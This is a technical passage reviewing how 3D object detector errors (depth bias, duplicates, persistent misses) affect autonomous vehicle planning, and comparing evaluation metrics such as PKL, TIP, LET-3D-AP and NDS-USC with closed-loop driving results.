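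Sudden changes are worse. If braking tilts the camera within 0.3 seconds and the detector leaves 0.2 degrees of the tilt uncorrected, its estimates for cars at 20, 30 and 40 metres shift to about 21, 32.3 and 44.1 metres. On top of their real motion, the cars seem to pull away at about 3, 8 and 14 m/s just as the vehicle starts to slow down for them, and a planner could respond by releasing the brakes. At a low frame rate, a large shift can also make the tracker swap two cars' identities. With an uncorrected tilt of half a degree, the box for a car at 30 metres lands at 36.4 metres, almost exactly on the track of a car queuing 6 metres behind it.

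Averaging over time removes little of such an error. In *Depth Estimation Matters Most*, Jing, Yu and colleagues (2022) replaced each output of a camera detector in turn with its true value and found that only distance made a large difference to tracking. They then combined several frames of each object, correcting for the vehicle's own motion. On Waymo data, the average distance error fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, a smaller drop than averaging two independent estimates should give. The comparison is loose because a network combined the frames rather than a simple average, but it suggests that much of the error persists from frame to frame.

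A shared error makes many objects appear to change speed at once, in a pattern that depends on their distance. Detecting this pattern requires comparing several tracks. A tracker could estimate the shared apparent motion from cars it assumes are parked and subtract it, provided most of them really are parked.

### How many frames to wait

Requiring more boxes before confirming a track removes brief false objects but also delays confirming real ones. A rule that requires n boxes adds n − 1 frame intervals to the confirmation time. The table shows the effect at 15 m/s, with the same 0.3-second delay, for an object that the detector first reports at the stated distance.

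| Rule | Extra wait | Distance driven | Braking for a stopped car at 40 m | Braking for a pedestrian at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 box | None | 0 m | 3.2 m/s² | 7.3 m/s² |
| 3 boxes, 10 frames a second | 0.2 s | 3 m | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 boxes, 10 frames a second | 0.4 s | 6 m | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 boxes and at least 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 4.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 boxes, 2 frames a second | 1.0 s | 15 m | 5.5 | Cannot stop |

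The rule of five boxes and half a second comes from *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026). Any of these rules leaves the vehicle enough room to stop for the car at 40 metres. If it waits for five boxes before braking for the pedestrian, however, it cannot stop in time, because even good tyres on a dry road limit deceleration to about 10 m/s².

Weng and colleagues measured the trade-off for cars on KITTI, with a lidar detector. Lengthening the wait from one frame to three cut false positives from 797 to 365 and raised misses from 693 to 788. Going from three to five removed only another 87 false positives and added 200 misses. Three frames looks like a good compromise for their detector, but the count weights every missed frame equally, whether the car is 60 metres away or about to be hit. Pang and colleagues found that the wait accounts for only half a percentage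 point of missed vehicles on Waymo, but that figure averages over each object's whole time in view, where a fifth of a second hardly matters.

A more direct measure is how long each object takes to appear in the output, which Caesar and colleagues define for nuScenes as the track initialization duration. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave several trackers the same lidar detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot and measured the share of people who had a stable track after a given delay. After 0.2 seconds, the tracker Fast-Poly had stable tracks for 45.0% of people, and their own, more selective tracker had them for 29.4%. By 0.4 seconds the two were almost level. Fast-Poly had a detection precision of 39.8% and the selective tracker 41.3%, so being more selective seems to have improved precision only slightly, though the trackers also differ in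 other ways.

Waiting for a detection to appear in three consecutive frames works best against errors that occur independently in each frame. If a duplicate appears independently in 30% of frames, it appears in three given consecutive frames only 2.7% of the time. But consecutive images look alike, so an ambiguity in one is usually present in the next. If a duplicate has a 90% chance of reappearing in the next frame, it appears in all three 24% of the time, and the three-frame rule removes very little.

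### Objects that stay missed

Persistence causes the opposite problem when the detector misses a real object. Many trackers calculate the probability that an object still exists and treat each miss as new, independent evidence against it. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a distant car that their lidar detector lost for three frames, probably in part because its dark paint absorbed the laser light. The tracker had been 99.9% sure of the car. If the detector independently misses a real car 5% of the time, the probability after three misses is

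0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11

So the tracker nearly stops tracking a car that is still there. The calculation is wrong because whatever caused the first miss, such as distance or dark paint, probably caused the other two as well.

Motro and Ghosh therefore add a hidden "detectable" state to each object. A detectable object produces a box with probability p, and an undetectable one never does. If the probability of being detectable was q before a miss, it is afterwards

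q(1 − p)/(1 − qp)

Between frames, q drifts back towards its long-run average. In the paper's example, this average is 0.95 and half the difference disappears in each frame. The calculated probability that the car still exists after three misses is 0.875. Assuming that a detectable car always produces a box gives roughly the same figure. If the car exists, the first miss has a probability of only 0.025, but each later one has a probability of 0.525, so the second and third misses are only weak evidence that the car is not there.

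The repair keeps false objects as well as real ones. Motro and Ghosh also give each track a probability of being "genuine" or "false". Without that, four roadside boxes in their example, each with a score of only 0.15, are together given a 99.8% probability of being a real object. The table shows the effect of both changes on MOTA, which is 1 minus the number of misses, false positives and identity switches per real object.

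| Detector | Both changes | Without "detectable" | Without "genuine or false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN (lidar) | 86.6% | 86.4% | 81.4% |
| VoxelJones (lidar) | 74.7% | 73.4% | 60.6% |
| MonoGRNet (camera) with sparse lidar | 46.5% | 45.7% | 33.4% |

The detectable state adds at most about one point of MOTA, while tracking false objects adds 5 to 14 points. The test covers ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. MOTA also gives no extra weight to losing track of a car directly ahead, where the detectable state would matter most.

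The larger gain may not carry over to duplicates, because the method assumes that false objects stand still and treats movement as a sign that an object is real. A same-ray copy that stays at 80% of the real car's distance seems to move, so the tracker's confidence in it would rise.

Some simpler tools do part of the same job. MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker* accepts a list of tracks that the sensors should currently be able to detect, and doesn't count misses against the others, such as a car hidden behind a van. Pang and colleagues let low-scoring boxes keep a track alive without changing its position. On Waymo, this reduced the rate of identity switches for vehicles from 0.46% to 0.08%. However, keeping a track is easier than knowing where the object is. In the pedestrian test by Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, SimpleTrack still had the right person in roughly the right place after one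 second without detections in 45% of cases, compared with less than 1% for most of the other trackers.

### From braking to lost speed

If the false car 40 metres ahead disappears after half a second of braking at 3.2 m/s², the vehicle loses 1.6 m/s. If the false car lasts two seconds, the vehicle loses 6.3 m/s, over 40% of its speed. Kaul and colleagues measure this loss with False Speed Reduction (FSR), the time a false object persists multiplied by the average braking it requires. For missed objects they use the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR), the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment while it was missed. MDR accounts for the object's own acceleration and is capped at 10 m/s². A third score, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

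The study ran three systems on the validation scenes of nuScenes and on Argoverse 2. Two use lidar and one combines lidar with cameras, so none is camera-only. The matching distance was 2 metres. The software scored an error only if it calculated that a collision was possible within five seconds, given moderate limits on acceleration. The table gives the results for cars. "Critical" means an MDR of at least 4 m/s² or an FSR of at least 2.5 m/s.

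| Dataset and system | Missed cars | Critical | False cars | Critical | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 |
| nuScenes, CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes, BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 2,024 | 56,614 | 312 | 5,315 |
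| Argoverse 2, CenterPoint | 8,162 | 1,560 | 108,054 | 372 | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2, BEVFusion | 8,617 | 1,827 | 7,490 | 100 | 1,780 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than CenterPoint, but its false cars required more braking in total. BEVFusion did far better on false cars but missed the most real ones. All three used a score threshold of 0.1, which is not equally strict for each detector, so the table doesn't show which is best.

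Most errors would hardly have affected the driving. On nuScenes, 70–84% of missed objects had an MDR below 2 m/s², and 76–93% of false objects had an FSR below 1 m/s. (The paper's abstract gives 65–93% for all errors.) The effect on steering would have been even smaller, with 98–99% of all errors below 1 m/s².

Even the counts of critical errors greatly overestimate the danger. Kaul and colleagues warn that about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were more than 1.75 metres to the side of the vehicle's path, and half of these were more than 20 metres to the side. The collision check ignores lanes and excludes only 2% of misses. A stricter check, which predicts one path for each vehicle and tests whether the boxes overlap, reduced the critical misses for cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47 and the critical false objects from 12,562 to 99. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores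 to find cases worth examining, but say the scores cannot replace closed-loop tests.

The paper's main example of a false object, from nuScenes, lasted 19 seconds and was about 20 metres ahead of the vehicle according to the figure caption, or 25 according to the text. The vehicle was driving at about 8 m/s. Braking for the false object never required more than 1.6 m/s² of deceleration, but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s, enough to bring the vehicle almost to a halt. The vehicle would have passed a fixed object within about three seconds, so the false one must have moved along with the vehicle. AB3DMOT may have linked several false boxes into one track.

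FSR is not an actual loss of speed. The recorded vehicle never braked for the false object, so the demand kept adding up. In the worst case, it reached 200 m/s. The average also leaves out frames without demand, while the duration includes them, so one second of demand at 3.2 m/s² within a ten-second error counts as 32 m/s.

FSR would need two further changes for camera-only detectors. First, an evaluator should set misplaced objects aside, as in a count of duplicates. Second, the evaluator should count only the braking that a copy adds to what the real object already requires. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped car 30 metres ahead, and the detector also reports a copy of that car at 24 metres. Stopping for the copy requires a deceleration of 5.8 m/s², but stopping for the real car already requires 4.4 m/s². Only the difference of 1.4 m/s² is unnecessary, while FSR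 would count all 5.8.

### When needless braking is dangerous

Buerkle and colleagues treat false objects as a matter of comfort rather than safety, and consider it harmless to place an object too near because the vehicle then drives more cautiously. That is reasonable for collisions with whatever is ahead, but it does not account for traffic behind the vehicle.

Suppose a driver follows 15 metres behind at the same 15 m/s and needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at a m/s², the follower must brake at

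225 / (2(15 + 225/(2a) − 22.5))

If the vehicle brakes at a = 3.2 m/s² for the false car 40 metres ahead, the follower must brake at about 4 m/s², which is hard but possible. At a = 6 m/s², the follower must brake at 10 m/s², the limit on a dry road. If the false car first appears 20 metres ahead, the vehicle must brake at 7.3 m/s², and the follower would hit it even with perfect brakes. If the false car vanishes after 0.3 seconds of braking, the follower loses only about 3 metres of the gap before reacting.

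The danger is therefore greatest when braking is hard and lasts a second or more. FSR can rank such cases wrongly. In one nuScenes scene, a false object that required braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds had an FSR of 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds had an FSR of 9.5 m/s. At 15 m/s, the follower in this example would need to brake at only 1.6 m/s² in the first case but at almost 6 m/s² in the second. Reporting the peak required braking alongside FSR would fix this.

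Unexpected braking most endangers people who follow closely with little protection, such as motorcyclists, and passengers standing in a shuttle bus. A following vehicle can't brake as hard on a wet road, and its driver has no reason to expect braking when the motorway ahead is empty. Incident records are needed to determine how often this leads to crashes.

Steering around a false detection can put other road users at risk. The vehicle needs a sideways acceleration of only about 0.8 m/s² to pass a false car 40 metres ahead with half a metre to spare, so a planner tuned for comfort may swerve towards a cyclist or a car in the next lane instead of braking. Copies of parked cars can have a similar effect. If a parked car's centre is 3 metres to the right of the vehicle's path, a copy at 70% of the distance is only 2.1 metres to the right, and the gap between the vehicle's side and the parked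 car appears to shrink from 1.2 metres to 0.3. If the detector instead places the whole row of parked cars 10% too far away, the gap appears 0.3 metres wider than it is, which puts anyone standing beside the cars at risk.

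## Choosing a score that reflects the effect on driving

Suppose two detectors each find 900 of the 1,000 cars in a test, and each also reports 100 false boxes. Detector A's false boxes lie beside the road. Detector B's are duplicates in the vehicle's own lane. Where the road bends, a car parked on the outside of the bend is straight ahead, and a nearer copy on the same camera ray lands in the lane. The confidence scores are invented:

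| Boxes | Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Above 0.5 | 850 | 850 |
| False | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Correct | 0.3 to 0.35 | 50 | 50 |
| False | Below 0.3 | 100 | 0 |

Average precision (AP) ranks boxes by score. All of A's correct boxes come before its first false one, so the plain area under its precision-recall curve is 0.900. B's last 50 correct boxes come after 100 false ones, where precision is about 0.90, so its AP is 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.895. If those 100 copies had scored higher than every correct box, B's AP would have been 0.67.

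The duplicates reappear when the detectors are compared at the planner's confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, detector A passes on 900 correct boxes and no false ones, while detector B also passes on 100 duplicates that appear as cars in the lane. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s with a 0.3-second delay must brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop for a duplicate 28 metres ahead, although the real car is 40 metres away and off the road. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the duplicates, but also the detections of 50 real cars.

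Computing precision and recall at the planner's threshold shows the difference and takes almost no extra computation. But precision still gives a false box in the lane the same weight as one behind a hedge.

### Two small errors in one frame

Errors shared across detections can also stop the vehicle when an error in a single detection would not. Suppose a street has parked cars on both sides, with 3.0 metres between them, and the planner needs 2.4 metres to drive through. If the detector places one car 15% too near, the car's estimated position shifts along the camera ray towards the middle of the street, and the estimated gap shrinks to about 2.6 metres. If it places the cars on both sides 15% too near, the estimated gap shrinks to 2.3 metres and the vehicle stops.

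Suppose a detector misplaces two cars across two frames. AP and the average position error are the same whether each frame has one misplaced car or the first frame has both. Any score that adds up errors object by object has this limitation, however it weights them. A score computed by running a planner on the whole scene can differ between the two cases.

### Comparing the plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced planning KL-divergence (PKL). It measures how much a plan changes when the detector's boxes replace the real objects:

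PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL(p(x_t+Δ | real objects) ‖ p(x_t+Δ | detected objects))

Here p is a planner's probability that the vehicle will be at position x at time t + Δ. The divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) is zero if P and Q are identical. The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded car trajectories. It receives a map and the boxes from the past 2 seconds, drawn from above, and predicts positions over the next 4 seconds.

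Suppose the planner assigns a 90% chance that the car will still be driving at a given future moment and a 10% chance that it will have stopped. If the detector places a duplicate box in the lane, these chances become 20% and 80%. That moment then adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 to the planning KL-divergence (PKL). A false box behind a hedge would add almost nothing.

When Philion and colleagues placed small false boxes at many positions around the vehicle, PKL rose most for boxes on the vehicle's likely path. In the worst scene for MEGVII, a lidar detector, a false box just ahead made a truck seem to be reversing, and the planner predicted that the vehicle would stop. A duplicate in the same place but with a different class barely changes PKL, because all classes are drawn in one layer of the planner's input. A vehicle whose planner handles each object separately could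 still react to the duplicate.

PKL also responds to a shared error, since a street that appears narrower changes the plan. However, it measures only how much the plan changes, so needless braking and a failure to brake can give the same value.

In an online survey with 730 responses, people agreed with PKL rather than NDS 79% of the time about which errors were more dangerous. The survey used only scenes on which the two scores disagreed, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. It also measured opinions about danger, not actual crashes.

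Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, computed PKL for all submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL ignores confidence scores, so they first had to choose a threshold. For three detectors they also varied the threshold for cars, with these results (lower is better):

| Threshold for cars | MonoDIS (camera) | MEGVII (lidar) | Noah (lidar) |
|---|---|---|---|
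| 0 | 4.23 | 1.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 3.94 | 1.23 | 0.82 |

Including low-scoring boxes more than doubles the camera detector's PKL, but the AP of its full list of boxes does not depend on the planner's threshold. The best threshold also differs between detectors, so using the same one for all would favour some.

Across all submissions, PKL and mAP ranked the detectors similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45. The choice of score therefore matters most when comparing good detectors, although the correlation can't show which ranking is right.

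PKL also depends on the traffic. At night, MonoDIS's mAP fell from 0.30 to 0.08, yet its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22, possibly because there were fewer objects to plan around. A higher PKL doesn't necessarily mean more false boxes either. A ring of 5 false cars at 3 metres gave a PKL of 199, and a ring of 30 gave 179, perhaps because 5 were already enough to keep the planner from moving the car.

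PKL scores from single frames can also mislead. In one frame examined in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024), adding one false car near the vehicle raised PKL from 0.68 to 20.7 for one lidar detector, but only from 3.7 to 5.2 for another. The first detector had already reported two false cars just ahead, and the added one probably blocked the remaining path. Deleting the nearest real car improved the second detector's PKL to 3.3. Over 100 frames, PKL was more sensitive to added false cars than to missing real ones, so it is better for finding duplicates than for finding missed objects.

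### Comparing the planner's reasons

A false object can bring a planner close to a different decision without changing the plan. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore compare utilities, the values by which a planner ranks its options. Their score, TIP, starts from the best action a* given the real objects. For every alternative a, it measures how much of its lead a* loses:

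Δξ(a) = [U_det(a*) − U_det(a)] − [U_real(a*) − U_real(a)]

TIP = min over a of Δξ(a)

U_det and U_real are the expected utilities given the detected and the real objects. TIP is 0 if no alternative gains utility relative to a*, and negative otherwise.

Suppose driving on has a utility of 0 on a clear road and −10 if it leads to a collision, while hard braking always has a utility of −5. A duplicate detection in the lane changes the utility of driving on from 5 above that of braking to 5 below it, so TIP is −10. If the duplicate is at the edge of the lane and lowers the utility of driving on only to −4, driving on is still 1 above braking. The vehicle still drives on, but TIP is −4.

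Li and Yang found many real scenes in which PKL was close to zero and TIP was not. In one, a false object caused a jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 76 m/s³, compared with a usual limit of about 1 m/s³, but PKL changed only mildly. A shared error affects TIP through the utilities of the whole scene. The effect of a duplicate with a different class depends on the planner, since one that adds a penalty for every detected object would count the same object twice.

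TIP also reflects the planner's limits. In one test, a vehicle at 14 m/s could brake at no more than 4 m/s² and needed about 30 metres to stop. Missing an obstacle at 30 metres gave a worse TIP than missing one at 20, because the vehicle would have hit the nearer one even if it had detected it. This helps identify errors that change the outcome, but the values no longer apply when the planner changes.

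Ten drivers also judged pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed. Their judgments matched TIP rather than NDS in 82% of comparisons, and TIP rather than PKL in 61%. The detectors in these tests used lidar, so the scenes probably contained fewer same-ray duplicates than a camera detector would produce.

### Changing the rule for a correct box

Other scores need no planner and change which boxes count as correct. *LET-3D-AP* (2022), developed at Waymo, tolerates part of a camera's distance error. For an object at distance d, the tolerance T is usually 10% of d, with a minimum for nearby objects. A box with an error e along the line of sight gets the affinity

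a = 1 − min(|e|/T, 1)

The evaluation slides each predicted box along its ray to the object, measures the overlap there, and matches each object with at most one box. LET-3D-AP is the average precision (AP) computed from these matches. A stricter version, LET-3D-APL, multiplies precision by the average affinity of the matched boxes.

For a stopped car at 30 metres, the tolerance is 3 metres. Copies at 24 and 37 metres remain false positives, and so does a second box at 29 metres if a better one has already been matched to the car. But the tolerance can also make a copy count as a correct detection. If the detector misses a hidden car at 37 metres, a copy of the front car at 34 metres can be matched to the hidden car.

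An 8% depth error shared by all detections does not lower LET-3D-AP, but it removes most of the precision in LET-3D-APL. Both scores would be the same if half the errors were in the opposite direction.

BEVFormer scored 50.7% for vehicles in ordinary 3D AP and 82.9% in LET-3D-AP, so it had found many vehicles but put them at the wrong distance. PointPillars, a lidar detector, scored 78.6% and 80.7% on the same two metrics. The paper concludes that camera detectors may work better in a vehicle than some lidar detectors if the rest of the system tolerates distance errors. That condition is hard to meet. PointPillars also scored higher than BEVFormer in LET-3D-APL, at 76.7% to 68.8%.

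Planning-aware average precision (P-AP) is stricter about distance, but only in one direction. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, first leave out hidden objects. They then reject any box whose nearest surface is more than 0.5 metres farther away than the real one. For the rest, they replace the distance between centres with the average distance between matching corners:

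d_c = ¼ × Σ_i ‖box corner i − object corner i‖

A duplicate is a false positive here as well, and a low score hides it just as it does in ordinary AP.

The test of P-AP was in effect a test of shared errors. Tanaka and colleagues took the true objects from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded drives, and moved either all those within 20 metres or all those beyond by the same amount. A planner then drove in closed loop.

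| Objects moved | mAP | Mean P-AP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m, 0.6 m nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 m, 0.6 m farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, 0.6 m nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, 0.6 m farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

mAP is the same in both directions, although placing nearby objects too far away made the driving clearly worse. P-AP reflects that, but it drops just as steeply for distant objects, where the driving hardly changed. The shift of 0.6 metres also happens to lie just beyond the 0.5-metre margin. A shift of 0.4 metres would have left P-AP at 100. And because P-AP adds up objects one at a time, the same shifts scattered over unrelated frames would give much the same value.

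Rotating objects by 15 degrees, which can make a row of parked cars look about to pull out, cut the driving score to 0.798. P-AP fell to 78.5, while mAP remained at 100.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, use a gradual penalty instead of a margin. They multiply the share of the object that the box covers by

min(1, d_object/d_box)

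where both distances run to the nearest corner. If the real corner is at 28 metres, a box corner at 31 metres gives 0.90 and one at 25 metres gives 1. The formula assumes as many boxes as objects, so it has no place for duplicates.

A later version, in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is

USC = IoGT × ADR

NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mAUSC)

IoGT is the share of the object's image area that the box covers, ADR is the geometric mean of the distance ratios at three points facing the vehicle, and mAUSC is the average of USC over matched boxes and classes. (The paper prints max instead of min in ADR, which would reward boxes for being too near and contradicts its statement that ADR stops at 1.)

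Unmatched duplicates affect NDS-USC only through mAP, which makes up a quarter of NDS-USC but half of NDS. USC falls if the detector places a group of cars too far away, but not if it places them too near, even though placing them too near is the error that stops the vehicle in the narrow street.

### Which scores have tracked driving

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared detector scores with driving performance in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector supplied detections to the same planner, PlanT, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the absolute values of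 the correlations.

| Score on recorded data | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

All five scores were useful for rough comparisons and took about four minutes to compute, whereas simulation took three days per detector. The study left the attribute error out of NDS. With the other four measures of box quality also removed, NDS still reached a correlation of 0.82, so part of its lead over AP comes from matching by centre distance instead of overlap. Giving nearby objects more weight raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours defensive vehicles, which complete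 less of their routes.

The two displacement scores measure how far the planned path moves when detections replace the true objects. A plan that stops the vehicle 2 metres early can therefore get the same score as one that drifts 2 metres into oncoming traffic. Because these scores had weaker correlations, Schreier and colleagues advised against relying on planner-centric scores alone. The study did not test PKL or TIP, so it remains open whether that advice applies to them.

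The study also provides little evidence about duplicates. The software removed boxes that scored below 0.3, applied NMS and passed on only objects it had tracked for four consecutive frames, so few brief duplicates would have reached the planner. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, even if the two versions of each design count as independent. NDS's lead over AP is therefore uncertain, and another planner could reverse it.

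Liao and colleagues (2026) repeat results from an earlier closed-loop simulation, in which the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS-USC. These results partly agree with those from CARLA, where NDS also ranked above mAP. The researchers designed NDS-USC themselves, so its higher correlation needs an independent test.

The camera detectors that Zhu and colleagues corrected for new vehicles give a looser comparison. With PDM-Closed, better detection scores came with a higher success rate for all three detectors, but with Diffusion Planner this held only for the two detectors trained on nuScenes. Diffusion Planner succeeded in 56.8% of events even when given the true objects, and a planner that often fails with perfect input is poorly suited to measuring a detector's errors, whether in simulation or inside PKL.

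*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight complete driving methods on two benchmarks and found no reliable link between displacement errors and closed-loop performance. A composite score that includes safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance. The collision component alone reached only 0.45, because most methods scored close to the maximum on it.

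### Training a detector for a safety score

Liao and colleagues also put a safety score into training. Their ego-centric overlap, EC-IoU, gives each point of a real object the weight

w = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

so that covering the end nearest the vehicle matters most. With α = 4, the near end of a 4.5-metre car facing the vehicle at 10 metres has a weight of 2.8 and the far end 0.4. At 30 metres the weights are 1.4 and 0.7.

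Two camera detectors, PGD and PETR, were trained for 12 epochs, then for 6 more with either the original loss or one based on EC-IoU. The EC-IoU loss produced small gains. With α = 4, PGD's mAP rose from 46.9% to 47.6% and its NDS-USC from 64.2% to 65.4%. PETR's NDS rose from 52.1% to 52.5% and its NDS-USC from 64.1% to 64.8%.

The effect was larger in SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans a path in one network. Adding the EC-IoU loss with α = 4 cut its collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. Choosing by NDS would therefore have favored the version with more collisions. But the nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 frames, so the lower collision rate corresponds to roughly five colliding frames instead of seven.

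These collisions also come from recorded drives, in which other road users don't react to the planned path. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of another driving model and found that those with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in closed loop. The SparseDrive result is therefore weak evidence that the method prevents crashes, though it is a good reason to test the method in closed loop.

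In the published example, PETR's box moves towards the vehicle after training with EC-IoU. If most boxes move this way, they share an error that the training was meant to introduce. This error leaves more room when the vehicle brakes for a car ahead, but less room between parked cars. Anyone who uses this loss should measure the average signed distance error before and after training with it, and test the vehicle in narrow streets.

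### A set of scores to use

NDS is the best-supported quick measure of general quality, but finding duplicates and correlated errors requires other scores as well.

| Purpose | Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare detectors during development | NDS | On all boxes, as in the benchmark |
| Check what reaches the planner | Precision, recall and duplicates by type | At the planner's threshold, with boxes in the lane listed separately |
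| Separate misplaced objects from missed ones | LET-3D-AP next to ordinary 3D AP | With a 10% tolerance |
| Find shared errors | Mean signed error and the frame's share of the variance | By frame, camera and vehicle |
| Find scenes where errors change the plan | PKL, or TIP if the planner has explicit utilities | With the vehicle's own planner, on the same scenes for every detector |
| Rank single errors by urgency | Peak braking demand | For each false or missed object near the vehicle's path |

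The braking scores of Kaul and colleagues ignore lanes, so the evaluator has to add the filter for the vehicle's path.

PKL and TIP give one value for all the errors in a scene. To measure the harm from duplicates, an evaluator can delete them from the recorded boxes and run the planner again. For correlated errors, the evaluator can swap position errors between frames, giving each object the percentage error of a similar object at a similar distance in another frame. This should hardly change AP or the average position error, because the errors themselves are the same, but it removes the correlation within each frame. If PKL improves, the correlation caused part of the harm. If PKL gets worse, the planner handles a scene that is shifted as a whole better than one whose objects have moved relative to each other.

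## Modelling a detector's errors and searching for those that cause a collision

Recorded drives contain only the errors that the detector made on them. To test how a planner handles a duplicate in a scene where the detector produced none, an engineer has to generate the error. A perception error model (PEM) can do this without images. It takes the true objects in a scene and returns a flawed list of boxes like the one a detector would output.

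The alternative is to simulate the camera images and run the real detector on them. This takes a lot of computing, and the detector may make different mistakes on simulated images than on real ones. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) presents PEMs as a way to make simulations more realistic without much computing or precise sensor models.

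In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues replaced a lidar detector in the CARLA simulator with a small network. This cut the time per simulated frame from 1.64 seconds to 0.09, mostly because the detector no longer had to run. The detector and the network both ran on a laptop processor, so the time saved would be smaller with a graphics card.

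A PEM also makes tests repeatable, because an engineer who saves the random numbers behind an error can replay that error against every new version of the planner. Software can also search the possible random numbers for errors that cause a collision, but it will only find errors that the model can produce.

### Three simpler designs

**Fixed Gaussian noise** adds a random error to every box, and the error's average and spread are the same for all objects of a class. Some versions also delete boxes at a fixed rate. Sadeghi and colleagues tested a version without deletions in a scenario where the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a parked car. The vehicle braked at full force with the real detector, but reached only 38% of full braking with Gaussian noise and 9% with the true objects. The vehicle braked late with the real detector because the detector had missed the parked car for a while,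 and noise on the position cannot reproduce such a miss.

In **zone-based models**, the errors depend on where an object is. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik et al., 2020) proposes dividing the surroundings into zones by distance and sensor coverage, and tests hand-made patterns of missed detections. A later version, *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian et al., 2023), estimates the errors from nuScenes recordings processed by Apollo, an open-source driving system. Its zones are 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, with separate values for four levels of visibility.

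Each zone has seven parameters. Two are the probabilities that the system detects an object after detecting it in the previous frame (a₁₁) and after missing it (a₀₁). The other five describe a Gaussian distribution of the errors in distance and direction. The long-run detection rate is

a₀₁ / (a₀₁ + 1 − a₁₁)

With a₁₁ = 0.9 and a₀₁ = 0.3, the system detects the object in 75% of frames, and each run of misses lasts 3.3 frames on average. If misses were independent, the same detection rate would give runs of 1.3 frames on average. At nuScenes' two labelled frames per second, these averages are 1.7 and 0.7 seconds.

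Piazzoni and colleagues simulated each of three scenarios 500 times per sensor setup. The vehicle came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model, and in none with the lidar model or the model of all sensors combined. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not identify the collision course. Some of those errors may be artificial. The researchers matched boxes to objects up to 10 metres away, so a box for one object could be counted as a misplaced box for another.

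**Per-object networks** replace the zones with a neural network. Sadeghi and colleagues' network takes inputs including an object's position, velocity, size and degree of occlusion, and returns the probability of detection and the average and spread of the position error. With this network in the parked-car scenario, the vehicle braked at full force at the same moment as with the real detector.

They then ran a larger test on CARLA's public driving routes, with a different lidar detector:

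| | Real detector | Per-object network | True objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
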